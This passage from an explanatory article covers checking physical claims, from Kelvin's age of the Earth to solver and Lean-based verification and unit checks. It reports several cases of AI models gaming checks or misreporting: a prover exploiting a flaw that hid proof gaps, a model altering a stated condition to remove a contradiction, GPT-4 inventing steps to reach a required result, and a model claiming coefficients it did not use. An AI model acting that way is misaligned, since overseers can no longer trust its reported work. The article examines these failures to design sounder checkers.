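Δ*T* is how much hotter the Earth was at the start than its surface is now, and κ is the thermal diffusivity of rock, which measures how quickly heat spreads through it. Kelvin's figures were roughly 3,900 °C, 36 °C per kilometre and 1.2 square millimetres per second, which give about 100 million years. He allowed for large uncertainties and put the date between 20 million and 400 million years ago. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

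Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of what he assumed, not because of his measurements or the law of conservation of energy. He combined that law with three assumptions: that the Earth is rigid, that its physical properties are the same throughout, and that it has no undiscovered source of energy. England, Molnar and Richter (*American Scientist*, 2007) report that even with the best modern measurements, his calculation would give between 24 million and 96 million years.

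Most accounts blame the last of these, because scientists later found that radioactive decay heats the Earth, supplying about half of the heat now flowing out. But that heat arises throughout 2,900 kilometres of rock, and in 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only about the outermost 100 kilometres, roughly 5% of the volume. England and colleagues show that adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer.

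John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the real mistake in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age before anyone knew of radioactive heat. In 1895 he argued in *Nature* that the deep interior might flow, carrying heat up to the base of a thin solid lid. The steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface would then last far longer. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, the measurements fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

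Kelvin thought he had good evidence against a flowing interior, because tidal studies showed that the outer part of the Earth was as rigid as steel. But a tide pushes on the rock for only a few hours. Perry replied that 1,000 million years is a long time, and alluded to shoemaker's wax, which Kelvin liked to use in a demonstration. The wax feels solid, but within a year bullets sink through it and corks rise. In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin answered by attacking a different suggestion of Perry's, that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. Kelvin's equation was correct for a rigid solid, but he had applied it outside its scope.

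Kelvin's estimate for the Sun did leave out an input, nuclear fusion, which is the Sun's actual source of energy. He and the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz supposed that the Sun shone by slowly shrinking under its own gravity, which could have kept it going for about 20 million years. Kragh recounts that Kelvin allowed for another source in 1862, when he predicted that the Sun would fail within many million years unless there were "sources now unknown to us". His ages for the Earth and the Sun roughly agreed, which must have reassured him, though each was wrong for a different reason.

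Kelvin's 1862 paper also soundly refutes an idea from the geologist Charles Lyell. Lyell had suggested that underground chemical reactions produce heat, the heat drives electric currents, and the currents separate the chemicals again, in an endless cycle. Kelvin compared this to a clock that winds itself. His argument did not depend on whether rock flows, because the cycle had no outside source of energy to replace what it lost. Deferring to geologists would not have given Kelvin the right age for the Earth either. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told him that geological history might have lasted 10 billion years, more than twice the true figure.

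### Belousov's oscillating reaction

In 1951 the Soviet chemist Boris Belousov mixed citric acid with bromate and a cerium catalyst and saw the solution change colour back and forth. Zhabotinsky and Rossi (2006), in *A brief tale on how chemical oscillations became popular*, recount that every chemical journal Belousov tried rejected his report. He published it in 1959 in an obscure booklet from his own institute. Chemists had also disbelieved the American chemist William Bray when he reported a different oscillating reaction in 1921. They thought it contradicted the second law of thermodynamics and blamed unknown impurities.

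The objection was partly right. At a fixed temperature and pressure, a closed mixture can only lose free energy, the part of its energy available for work, as it reacts. Its free energy is lowest at equilibrium, where it settles. Its concentrations can't swing through equilibrium the way a pendulum swings through its resting point, because moving away from equilibrium would mean regaining free energy.

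Belousov's oscillating mixture obeyed the second law. The reaction steadily used up bromate and citric acid while the cerium switched back and forth between two forms of different colour. Free energy fell the whole time, and such a reaction stops oscillating once it has used up enough of its ingredients. By 1955 the chemist Ilya Prigogine had shown in theory that oscillations could arise far from equilibrium. Belousov's critics had relied on a consequence of the second law that holds near equilibrium, but his mixture was far from equilibrium.

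They might have noticed that their objection ruled out too much. They meant it to apply to uniform solutions, but Anatol Zhabotinsky, who improved Belousov's recipe and explained how the reaction works, points out that the laws of thermodynamics apply equally to uniform and non-uniform systems. Chemists had long known of non-uniform systems that oscillate, such as a drop of mercury that pulses in acid. A checker can easily test an argument the same way, because an argument that would also rule out something everyone accepts contains a mistake.

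The second law may not be the only reason for the delay. Richard Field, who helped work out the reaction's detailed mechanism, writes in *The Luck of Good Timing in Science* that Belousov's discovery languished because Prigogine's work on such systems was only beginning. Without a theory, even a chemist who believed the report could do little with it.

### Shechtman's forbidden crystal

On 8 April 1982 the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Crystallographers knew a proof that no crystal could have fivefold or tenfold symmetry. "There can be no such creature", Shechtman said to himself in Hebrew, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011).

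The proof concerns patterns that repeat at regular intervals, as wallpaper does. Suppose that such a pattern looks the same after a fifth of a turn about a point A, and also about B, the nearest other such point. Rotating B about A by 72 degrees one way, and A about B by 72 degrees the other way, gives two new points. These must also be centres of fivefold symmetry, but they are only 0.38 times as far apart as A and B, which contradicts the choice of B as the nearest. With quarter turns the new points are just as far apart as the old ones, and with sixths of a turn they coincide, so neither leads to a contradiction.

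The theorem is correct and belongs in the top row of the ranking, but it applies only to repeating patterns. Shechtman's evidence was a set of sharp spots, and crystallographers applied the theorem to it because they believed that only repeating arrangements of atoms produce such spots. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) explains that scientists had assumed since the work of René-Just Haüy in 1784 that long-range order requires repetition. This assumption was false, and it belonged in the bottom row as an empirical regularity.

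In the 1970s Roger Penrose had already devised a counterexample, a tiling with fivefold symmetry that is ordered but never repeats. Alan Mackay reported in 1982 that shining light through an image of the tiling's corner points produced a diffraction pattern of separate spots. After Shechtman and his colleagues published in 1984, the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to any solid that gives an essentially discrete diffraction pattern.

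Some of the resistance was reasonable, because sceptics had a more familiar explanation. Ordinary crystals that have grown together at an angle, known as twins, can imitate fivefold symmetry. Shechtman had ruled out twinning, but it took him a long time to persuade others. Not every rejection appealed to a law. Banks (2011), in *Quasicrystal discovery bags 2011 chemistry Nobel*, reports that the *Journal of Applied Physics* turned down the original paper on the grounds that it would not interest the physicists who read the journal.

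### How patent offices treat perpetual motion

As a matter of policy, patent offices reject some claims solely because they contradict a physical law. Under *Section 4* of the UK Intellectual Property Office's manual for examiners, last updated in January 2024, an invention must be capable of industrial application, and one that works in a way "clearly contrary to well-established physical laws" does not meet this requirement. The manual's example is a perpetual motion machine.

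Examiners decide on the balance of probabilities, but the manual adds a safeguard for applications based on doubtful science. The safeguard comes from a court case about BlackLight Power, a company whose inventions relied on a disputed theory of the hydrogen atom. Where there is substantial doubt about a question of fact, the examiner asks whether the applicant's evidence gives a reasonable prospect that the theory would prove valid at a full trial with expert witnesses. If it does, the application goes forward. Hearing officers applying this test have considered whether the theory fits accepted ones, whether it makes predictions that evidence supports, and how far scientists in the field accept it. The office doesn't apply the test to perpetual motion machines, because it sees no substantial doubt about whether they could work.

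Applying the policy mostly means deciding what kind of claim an application makes. In a decision on an application entitled "Perpetual motion heat engines", the UK Intellectual Property Office reports that its examiner found it unclear whether the invention was a perpetual motion machine. If it was, the examiner thought the office had to refuse the application.

Under the European Patent Office's *Insufficient disclosure*, a claim to what a perpetual motion machine does attracts an extra objection that a claim to its structure alone does not. This is sensible, because anyone can build an arrangement of magnets and coils, and conservation of energy rules out only the surplus energy.

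A demonstration does not change the outcome unless it measures that surplus. A video can show that a rotor turns, but not how much energy went in. In *T 1603/13* (2019), an applicant showed the European Patent Office's appeal board videos of a magnetic rotor that appeared to run on its own feedback current. The board found that the invention violated conservation of energy and that the application did not explain how to put it into practice.

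This policy is safer than the rejections of Belousov and Shechtman because a perpetual motion machine, by definition, has no outside source of energy and uses up no fuel. The applicant's own description puts the machine within the law's scope, so the examiner doesn't have to assume it. Belousov's critics, by contrast, assumed equilibrium, which he hadn't mentioned in his report. Experience also supports the policy, as a British hearing officer noted in *O 151 93* that people had built many such machines and shown none to work.

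### Recording a law with its scope

A checker should therefore record each law with its scope and, when it rejects a claim, state which scope condition would have to fail for the claim to be true. Perry looked for such a condition in Kelvin's work, examining the assumptions because he thought it hopeless to expect an error in the arithmetic.

Take a claim that a sealed box weighing one kilogram gives out 100 watts of heat for a year. A bare appeal to conservation of energy would reject it. A proper record might read as follows:

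- **Law:** the energy that leaves the box cannot exceed the energy that enters it plus the energy stored inside.
- **System boundary:** the walls of the box.
- **Conditions for rejecting the claim:** nothing supplies energy from outside, and the box does not store enough to last a year.
- **What would save the claim:** a hidden supply, or a store of about 3.2 gigajoules.

The last line gives the checker something to look up. Burning a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 0.14 gigajoules, and no chemical fuel releases more per kilogram, so a chemical store would run out within weeks. But a kilogram of plutonium-238, which powers some spacecraft, gives off more than 500 watts, and its output takes 88 years to halve. The claim is therefore impossible for a box that runs on chemical fuel but possible for one that contains a fifth of a kilogram of plutonium.

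Some condition could always fail, if only because nature might contain an undiscovered source of energy. The ranking of laws helps here too, since the checker can ask how much else would have to be wrong for each condition to fail. Kelvin had reason to worry about his rejection of an older Earth, because it would fail if rock that seems rigid for hours flowed over millions of years, and he kept a jar of wax that behaved in just that way. Someone who rejects a motor with no fuel has no such reason to worry, because that rejection would fail only if there were a new source of energy that every earlier experiment had missed.

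## Turning a sentence into something a program can check

Neuro-symbolic checking starts by translating a sentence into a form a program can test, because a program can compare two numbers exactly but can't compare a sentence with a law. The program tests only the translation, so even an exact check doesn't detect translation mistakes.

### From a sentence to an inequality

Suppose an advertisement states that a 1,500-kilogram electric car goes 1,200 km on 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. The translation takes seven steps.

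1. Split the claim into statements that can be true or false separately. Here they concern the car's mass, the distance and the energy. If the advertisement also calls the car comfortable, no law can test that part.
2. Extract each quantity with its unit. 60 kWh is 216 megajoules and 1,200 km is 1.2 million metres. Energy divided by distance is force, so the battery can supply an average of 180 newtons over the journey.
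3. Fix the system boundary. It encloses the car and its battery, and nothing recharges the battery on the way.
4. List the unstated conditions and give each a range. The advertisement leaves out the speed, the tyres, the shape of the car, the wind and the slope of the road.
5. Write the constraint. The force the car needs can't exceed the force the battery can supply.
6. Pass the constraint and the ranges to a solver or a proof checker.
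7. Turn the result back into words, along with the conditions it depends on.

On a level road in still air, a car at a steady speed has to overcome only the resistance of its tyres and of the air. This takes a force of

*F* = *C m g* + ½ *ρ A v*²

where *C* is the rolling coefficient of the tyres, *m* the mass of the car, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *ρ* the density of the air, *A* the drag area (the car's frontal area, adjusted for its shape) and *v* the speed. With a rolling coefficient of 0.008, a drag area of 0.6 square metres and air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the results are:

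| Steady speed | Tyres | Air | Force needed | Distance on 60 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 118 N | 25 N | 143 N | about 1,510 km |
| 47 km/h | 118 N | 61 N | 179 N | about 1,210 km |
| 100 km/h | 118 N | 278 N | 396 N | about 550 km |

The car can therefore go 1,200 km at any steady speed up to about 47 km/h. The advertisement doesn't state a speed, so the checker can't reject the claim, even though few buyers would have such a slow journey in mind. At 30 km/h the journey would take 40 hours, and the motor, electronics and lights together could use up no more than a fifth of the energy.

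### When to reject a claim

Write *s* for the quantities that a claim states, *u* for the conditions it leaves out, and *U* for the set of values that those conditions could reasonably take. Let *D*(*s*, *u*) be the amount by which the claim breaks the constraint, which for the car is the force needed minus the force available. The rule is then:

Reject the claim only if *D*(*s*, *u*) > 0 for every *u* in *U*.

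This is the same as requiring the smallest value of *D* over *U* to be above zero. The *u* that gives this value is the most favourable reading.

When several laws apply, a single *u* has to satisfy all of them. Suppose the advertisement adds that the journey took 12 hours, an average of 100 km/h. The energy is sufficient at 30 km/h but not at the 100 km/h that the timing requires. A checker that tested each constraint at its own most favourable speed would accept the claim. Varying the speed doesn't help, because the power needed to push through air rises with the cube of the speed. A steady 100 km/h therefore uses less energy than any mixture of faster and slower driving with the same average.

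Even when the claim specifies a motorway speed, the checker must give the other conditions values that favour the claim. A rolling coefficient of 0.005 and a drag area of 0.4 square metres are lower than those of nearly any car on sale, but the car would still need 259 newtons at 100 km/h. Starting 1,000 metres higher than the finish would offset only 12 newtons of that. The checker can therefore reject the claim for a car of ordinary shape, though a drag area of 0.2 square metres would reduce the force to 166 newtons and make the claim possible.

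The rule doesn't set the width of *U*. Wide ranges cause misses, because almost any claim is possible under some far-fetched condition, and narrow ranges cause false alarms. Someone has to set the ranges using knowledge of the subject, such as cars, and for a new material they may have to come from a simulation.

### Handing the inequality to a solver

A few lines of ordinary code can check the car example. When many conditions interact, a checker can use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a list of variables and conditions and searches for values that meet all the conditions at once. It returns such values, proves that none exist, or stops without an answer.

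To apply the rejection rule, the checker gives the solver the ranges and the requirement that the car *succeeds*. If the speed can range from 30 to 130 km/h, the solver returns a speed that works, such as 30 km/h, and the checker can report it as the condition under which the claim holds. If the claim fixes the speed at 100 km/h, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This result rules out every combination of values within the ranges, which testing examples could not do.

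*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses the same logic in reverse by searching for a counterexample to a mathematical condition, such as one needed to show that a system stays safe. It lets any bounded parameter vary within its bounds, so "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the condition holds for every allowed value. A language model chooses whether to send each condition to Lean, a language for writing proofs, or to solvers such as Z3 and dReal, but an exact program judges whether the condition holds. The model is instructed not to change the condition, and a separate check follows each solver's result.

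Solvers can in principle settle any question that involves only adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, but no method can settle every question that also involves sines. The solver dReal handles such functions by allowing a small numerical tolerance. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is still reliable, but "satisfiable" means only that the conditions hold or very nearly hold. dReal therefore suits a checker for which reliable rejections matter most.

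Some systems that use a solver also rely on a language model as a judge. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) describes a solver that accepts conditions written in ordinary language. The program checks each one by prompting a language model with it and the proposed values. The model returns true or false, so the combined result is only as reliable as those outputs.

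### Proving physics in Lean

Definitions, statements and proofs in Lean are all code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. To refute the car claim in Lean, a language model would write a proof that no allowed combination of speed and shape satisfies the inequality. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from its premises. If the model finds no proof, the claim may be sound, or the model may not be good enough to find one.

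Lean's main library, Mathlib, covers mathematics but has no ready-made forces or temperatures. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PhysLib, a library that adds the seven basic units of measurement and a growing collection of physical laws, mostly from mechanics. PhysLib includes the laws as definitions because they come from experiments and Lean cannot test them.

The same researchers wrote LeanPhysBench, a set of 200 problems from university textbooks and competition books. They turned each question into a statement that the known answer is correct, which the model has to prove. One expert wrote each statement in Lean and at least two others checked it. In one simple example, an object's position after *t* seconds is 3*t*² − 2*t* metres, and the model has to prove that its acceleration is 6 metres per second squared and its starting velocity is −2 metres per second.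 The statement includes the formula for constant acceleration, so the proof needs only algebra.

A problem counts as solved if the kernel accepts at least one of the model's 16 attempts. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) later added a search method that breaks a proof into smaller goals and uses the kernel's results to choose which to pursue.

| Model | Without PhysLib in the prompt | With PhysLib |
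|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, trained for mathematics | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| The same prover with Vamshi and Yang's search | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Gemini and Claude improved by more than 30 percentage points when they could read the library, while the small specialised prover hardly changed. Knowing how to prove theorems seems to help less here than being able to learn new definitions. None of the three general models solved any of the 34 hardest problems. Current models would very likely do much better, since the models tested are all either small or more than a year old, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that frontier models have nearly saturated the leading physics benchmarks.

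A high score would still not show that a model can check claims, because the experts had already done the translation. Careful translation can also expose mistakes. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports a significant error that researchers found in a published particle-physics paper when they rewrote its argument in Lean. They had picked the paper because they expected it to be easy and probably correct.

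A checker must also check that a proof is complete. Lean lets programmers mark a gap with the word "sorry", and graders normally scan for it. Vamshi and Yang found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a flaw that hides such gaps. The model appeared to solve 44 of 659 problems from a mathematics competition with their search method and 128 attempts per problem, but 19 of those proofs depended on a hidden gap. Using Lean to list the axioms behind each proof exposed these gaps. None of the accepted physics proofs had this defect.

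### Exact judges and language-model judges

Proof checkers need a complete formal statement, which most scientific writing doesn't provide. Some newer systems work on ordinary text instead, using both rules and language models.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* splits a scientific answer into atomic propositions that a judge can assess separately. For example, it splits "the kinetic energy is ½*mv*², with a mass of 2 kg and a speed of 3 m/s, giving 9 joules" into a law, two measurements and a calculation. When a proposition fails, the system discards it and writes a new continuation from the propositions that passed.

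The system relies mainly on another language model to judge a single statement. It first compares the wording with a list of patterns for common violations and gives any match a risk score of 0.95. It then asks the language model for a score, checks that the text agrees with any equations or pictures, and takes the highest of the weighted results. The pattern matching follows exact rules, but it only compares wording and doesn't calculate anything. In the paper's main illustration, the system rejects the statement that the normal force (the push of a surface on an object) does work. The rejection is correct for a block sliding down a fixed slope but wrong for a passenger in a rising lift, and a text pattern alone can't distinguish these cases. The paper also describes using algebra software and theorem provers to decide whether one statement follows from another.

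The system uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how much risk to tolerate. Physicists mark which statements in a sample of answers are valid, and the method chooses a threshold that would have kept only valid statements in about 90% of those answers. If new problems resemble the sample, the system will keep only valid statements in at least 90% of the new answers on average. This guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but the system then has to discard more statements. The guarantee doesn't give the probability that any particular claim is valid, and it may not apply to a press release, which may not resemble the sample.

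On PhyX, a set of illustrated physics problems, the system scored 91.7% for scientific validity, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 alone. But an answer can evidently pass the judge's check at every step and still be wrong, since the system gave the right final answer only 50.1% of the time, barely more than the 49.8% of DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model.

In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study mistakes made before any calculation. In one of their problems, a ball rolls along a horizontal rail and then down a curved track through an electric field. The model gave the two ends of the horizontal rail different heights, and its equations then produced a negative value for the square of the ball's speed, which is impossible. The model removed the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of correcting the height. The researchers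 call this "modeling drift".

The same habit would make a claim checker pass claims it should reject. Choosing the most favourable reading also means adjusting conditions until a claim works, but only conditions that the claim leaves open. To guard against changing the stated quantities, a checker can record them before it starts and compare them afterwards.

Yang and colleagues trained models to state their axioms explicitly. A model first lists the objects, constraints and governing equations, then writes its solution as pseudocode, a simplified form of program. The training uses two scores. For the first, GPT-4o mini, a small language model, extracts the laws and assumptions from the model's list and from a correct list. A fixed formula then measures how much the two sets overlap, although GPT-4o mini also determines whether differently worded entries match.

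For the second score, another small language model translates the pseudocode into Python, and a program tests the code using 147 templates of physical laws. The tests check conserved quantities and whether the steps agree with the final answer. They also change the inputs to see whether the output responds as it should. In the car example, doubling the battery's energy at a fixed speed and weight should double the distance. The tests are exact, but they run on code that a language model has translated. Training this way raised scores by up to 12.2 percentage points on PhysReason, a set of 1,200 physics problems. The tests run only during training.

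A program can also check explanations exactly without using physical laws. Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interaction Language Model*, built a network of causes and effects in molecular diffusion from published papers, and a program accepts an explanation only if the network contains every step. The system refused up to 93.5% of questions about connections missing from the network, while Claude Opus 4.7 invented an explanation for each one. However, physics may allow a connection that is missing from the extracted literature. The check also depends on the language model that extracted the connections. Because the program relies on published sources, it would reject a correct explanation that nobody had published.

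### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Proving a mistranslated claim does not prove the original. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who must show that an object accelerating steadily from rest travels ½*at*² metres in *t* seconds. A careless translation defines "distance travelled" as ½*at*², which makes the claim true by definition. Lean accepts the proof, although it contains no physics. A faithful translation would start with an object whose acceleration is constant and derive the distance from that.

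Similar mistakes could defeat a check of the car or of a motor with no fuel:

| Translation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The energy needed for 1,200 km is *defined* as 60 kWh | The car passes by definition, whatever its speed |
| "Force available minus force needed is at least zero", in natural numbers | At 100 km/h the car passes, because Lean's natural numbers stop at zero and 180 − 396 gives 0 |
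| "Output divided by input is at most 1", for a motor with no input | The motor passes, because Lean defines division by zero as zero |
| The stated speed of 100 km/h is left out | The car passes, because the solver can choose 30 km/h |
| "Reject if the constraint fails for *some* speed" | A sound claim with no stated speed fails, because the car can't manage 1,200 km at 100 km/h |

Researchers have found these kinds of mistakes in real translations. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists the subtraction rule among the causes of faulty statements. Yin and colleagues found a published benchmark problem in which the wrong order of "for every" and "there exists" made the statement trivially true. In another, the statement was supposed to establish the effect of a quantum algorithm but included that effect as an assumption.

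Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translation goes wrong, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They gave GPT-5.2 a search tool, a drafting tool and error messages from Lean. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check by two language models for whether the meaning was preserved. Human reviewers examined every translation that compiled but failed this check, and a majority confirmed that 54 of them, more than a quarter of all the translations that compiled, differed in meaning from the textbook.

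Lean's error messages contributed to the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 these messages without the other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these, up from 45, but rejected 76, up from 9. A model that revises its translation until the errors stop may end up with a statement that is easier to write but no longer means the same as the original.

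Newer models do far better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but two other models reviewed the 54 more closely and classified only 4 as real errors. Most of the other rejections were due to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the true number of errors could be higher. Both translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

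These rates are for mathematics, where the original statement is already fairly precise. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of translations from graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning. Translating a physical claim also requires deciding which equations describe the device, and Yin and colleagues point out that no proof assistant can check that decision, even in principle. The error rate for claims in advertisements and press releases could well be higher.

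One safeguard is to translate the formal version back into ordinary language and compare it with the original sentence. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this can hide mistakes, because a model may restore the intended meaning when it translates back. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) has a model translate the new sentence into formal terms again, then uses a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Translations that failed this test changed the meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. The method can't catch a misreading that the model repeats each time.

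Shared definitions also make errors easier to catch. Yin and colleagues turned most of a quantum computing textbook into 1,019 Lean problems that use a common library. For a typical exercise or theorem, 84% of the definitions behind it are also used in at least one other, so a wrong definition would probably make some other proof fail. A checker gains the same protection by using one tested formula for air resistance in every claim about a vehicle, instead of having a language model write a new one each time.

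A person still needs to review the choice of ranges and system boundary. For the car, the checker might output: "Impossible at a steady 100 km/h on a level road in still air, for any drag area above 0.4 square metres and any rolling coefficient above 0.005." An engineer can see what the program assumed, and can object if the car has an unusually slim body.

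## Checking units, dimensions and arithmetic

To check the claim about the electric car, someone had to choose ranges for its speed, tyres and shape. Checks of units and arithmetic need far fewer choices because they test whether the parts of a claim agree with each other. A program can do them exactly, with very little computation.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

The *dimension* of a quantity is the kind of thing it measures, whatever the unit. Feet, metres and miles all measure length. The international system of units has seven base dimensions, but mechanics needs only mass, length and time. A program can therefore store the dimension of any mechanical quantity as three exponents.

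| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Force | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Energy | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Torque | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Power | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Pressure | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Angle, percentage or other pure number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To check an equation, the program follows three rules:

1. When quantities multiply, add their exponents. When they divide, subtract them. A square root halves them.
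2. When quantities stand on either side of an equals sign, or the equation adds, subtracts or compares them, require identical exponents.
3. Inside an exponential, a logarithm or a sine, require a pure number.

The second rule holds because a law of nature can't depend on the choice of units. A man's mass plus his height comes to 81.8 in kilograms and metres but 260 in kilograms and centimetres, so the sum can't appear in a law. The third rule follows from the second. An exponential is the sum 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + …, and if *x* were a length, this would add a number to a length and an area.

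Ordinary writing often breaks these rules without being wrong. "Your maximum heart rate is 220 minus your age" subtracts years from beats per minute, but the rule of thumb is consistent once you write out its units: 220 beats per minute, less one beat per minute for each year of age. News reports also describe batteries that "store 100 megawatts", although a megawatt is a unit of power and a battery stores energy. The most favourable reading is that the battery can deliver 100 megawatts and the report omits how long it can do so. A checker should ask for the missing duration rather than call the battery impossible.

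### What the pendulum shows about passing

Suppose a model states that the time a pendulum takes to swing there and back is proportional to √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the pendulum's length. The units of *g*/*L* are 1/s², so its square root has units of 1/s. The formula fails the check because a time must be in seconds. The inverse, √(*L*/*g*), has units of seconds and passes.

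The formula for a pendulum's period is 2π√(*L*/*g*), but 3π√(*L*/*g*) also passes a dimensional check, because 2π and 3π are both pure numbers. For a pendulum one metre long, the first gives 2.0 seconds and the second 3.0. The check also cannot detect a wrong sign, a radius used in place of a diameter, or a missing ½ in the formula for kinetic energy.

A dimensional check can't always identify the kind of quantity. Torque, the turning effect of a force, has the same dimensions as energy. Turning a bolt through a full circle against a torque of 100 newton-metres takes 628 joules, while holding the spanner still at the same torque transfers no energy. The energy transferred is the torque multiplied by the angle turned, and the angle is a pure number, so it doesn't change the dimensions. A careful checker records what each quantity is as well as its dimensions.

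### What the Buckingham pi theorem adds

While the rules above test an existing formula, the *Buckingham pi theorem* restricts which formulas are possible. If a physical equation relates *n* quantities, and *k* of their exponent lists are independent, meaning that none of the *k* is a combination of the others, then the equation can always be written as a relation between *n* − *k* pure numbers, each a product of powers of the original quantities. Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, set out the theorem in general form in 1914. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had proved special cases in 1878.

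For the pendulum, take the period *t*, the length *L*, the mass of the bob and *g*. There are four quantities and three independent lists, which leaves one pure number, *gt*²/*L*. The mass can't appear in it, because no other quantity contains mass and so nothing could cancel it. With only one pure number, the law has to be

*gt*²/*L* = a constant,

and the period must be proportional to √(*L*/*g*). The theorem doesn't supply the constant, which is 4π².

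Without knowing any mechanics, a checker could use this to reject the claim that a heavier bob swings more slowly. The rejection assumes that the list of quantities is complete. If the density of the air matters too, there are five quantities and two pure numbers, and the second compares the mass of the bob with the mass of the air around it. The bob's mass can then affect the swing, as it does when a ping-pong ball replaces a steel one. The list also omits the width of the swing, which matters because a pendulum released from a horizontal position takes 18% longer than the small-swing formula predicts.

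The same reasoning gives the air resistance formula from the car example, except for the factor of ½. If the force depends only on the density of the air, the speed and the drag area, it must equal a constant times density times area times the square of the speed. Someone who claims that a car's air resistance rises in proportion to its speed must therefore name another quantity that affects it, such as the viscosity of the air.

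### From broken derivations to rare unit errors

Two years ago, a good model could break these rules in an otherwise fluent derivation. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, gave GPT-4 a set of starting equations and a result to derive from them. They checked 179 of its derivations by hand and accepted 79%. One attempt at Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it enters glass, set the speed of light times the sine of an angle equal to a refractive index times the same sine. A refractive index is a pure number and a speed is not, so a simple check of dimensions would have caught the error. Another derivation had correct dimensions throughout but cancelled two integrals, which is valid only if the electric field and the charge density are the same everywhere.

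The researchers then removed one or two of the starting equations, so that the model had to recall them or find another route. The derivations got worse, and removing the second equation did more damage than removing the first. GPT-4 often worked backwards from the required result, inventing intermediate steps to reach it. In one case it defined two quantum-mechanical vectors as ordinary numbers because the final line needed something in their place.

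Later tests found few errors of this type. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark on the physics of solids and liquids, sorted the mistakes of 17 models by cause. No model made more than 6 unit or dimensional errors, while each made between 123 and 325 errors in choosing or using physical concepts. Models have improved since then. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists corrected faulty questions and grading. The 2024 failures don't show how a current model handles a well-posed problem.

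Long calculations are still a weak point for models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 problems from textbooks on the atmosphere. The models had to answer by writing a program, which the researchers ran, and an answer within 5% counted as correct. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6%, and the weakest general model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 41.1%. One recurring type among the hardest problems was a long chain of multiplications in mixed units, where an error at one step made every later result wrong. In another, models mixed up related quantities, such as radius and diameter.

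Many of the remaining errors would pass a dimensional check. One problem asked how smoke spreads on an overcast night and specified Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 used a different set but stated that it had used Turner's. Both sets give the plume's width as a length, so the units would not reveal the substitution. The researchers also changed one condition in some problems so that the usual method no longer applied. Models failed on between 3% and 36% of the altered versions of problems they could otherwise solve, with weaker models failing more. In the clearest case of a formula used outside its valid range, seven of nine model configurations gave exactly the wrong value the researchers had predicted. These models failed to check whether the formula applied, and checking units would not reveal that error.

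### Same dimension, different unit

Pascals and atmospheres both measure pressure, so adding a value in one to a value in the other passes a dimensional check, but the result is meaningless unless the units are converted first. For example, Bernoulli's equation relates pressure, speed and height in a smoothly flowing liquid. For water at a pressure of 1 atmosphere and a speed of 10 metres per second, the pressure term is 101,325 pascals and the speed term is 50,000 pascals. A model that enters the pressure as "1" gets a total of 50,001 for these two terms, about a third of the correct 151,325.

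Solovyova's *Improving LLM Accuracy in Physics* describes a benchmark that generates new questions from 28 physical laws and deliberately adds mixed units, misleading hints ("My colleague says...") and formulas that invite errors. Software for algebra and units grades the answers, not a language model. The post reports 0% accuracy on Bernoulli's equation and attributes it to confusion between pascals and atmospheres. However, the post is a second-hand account that names neither the benchmark nor its makers, and a grading fault could also produce a score of exactly zero, so the figure deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

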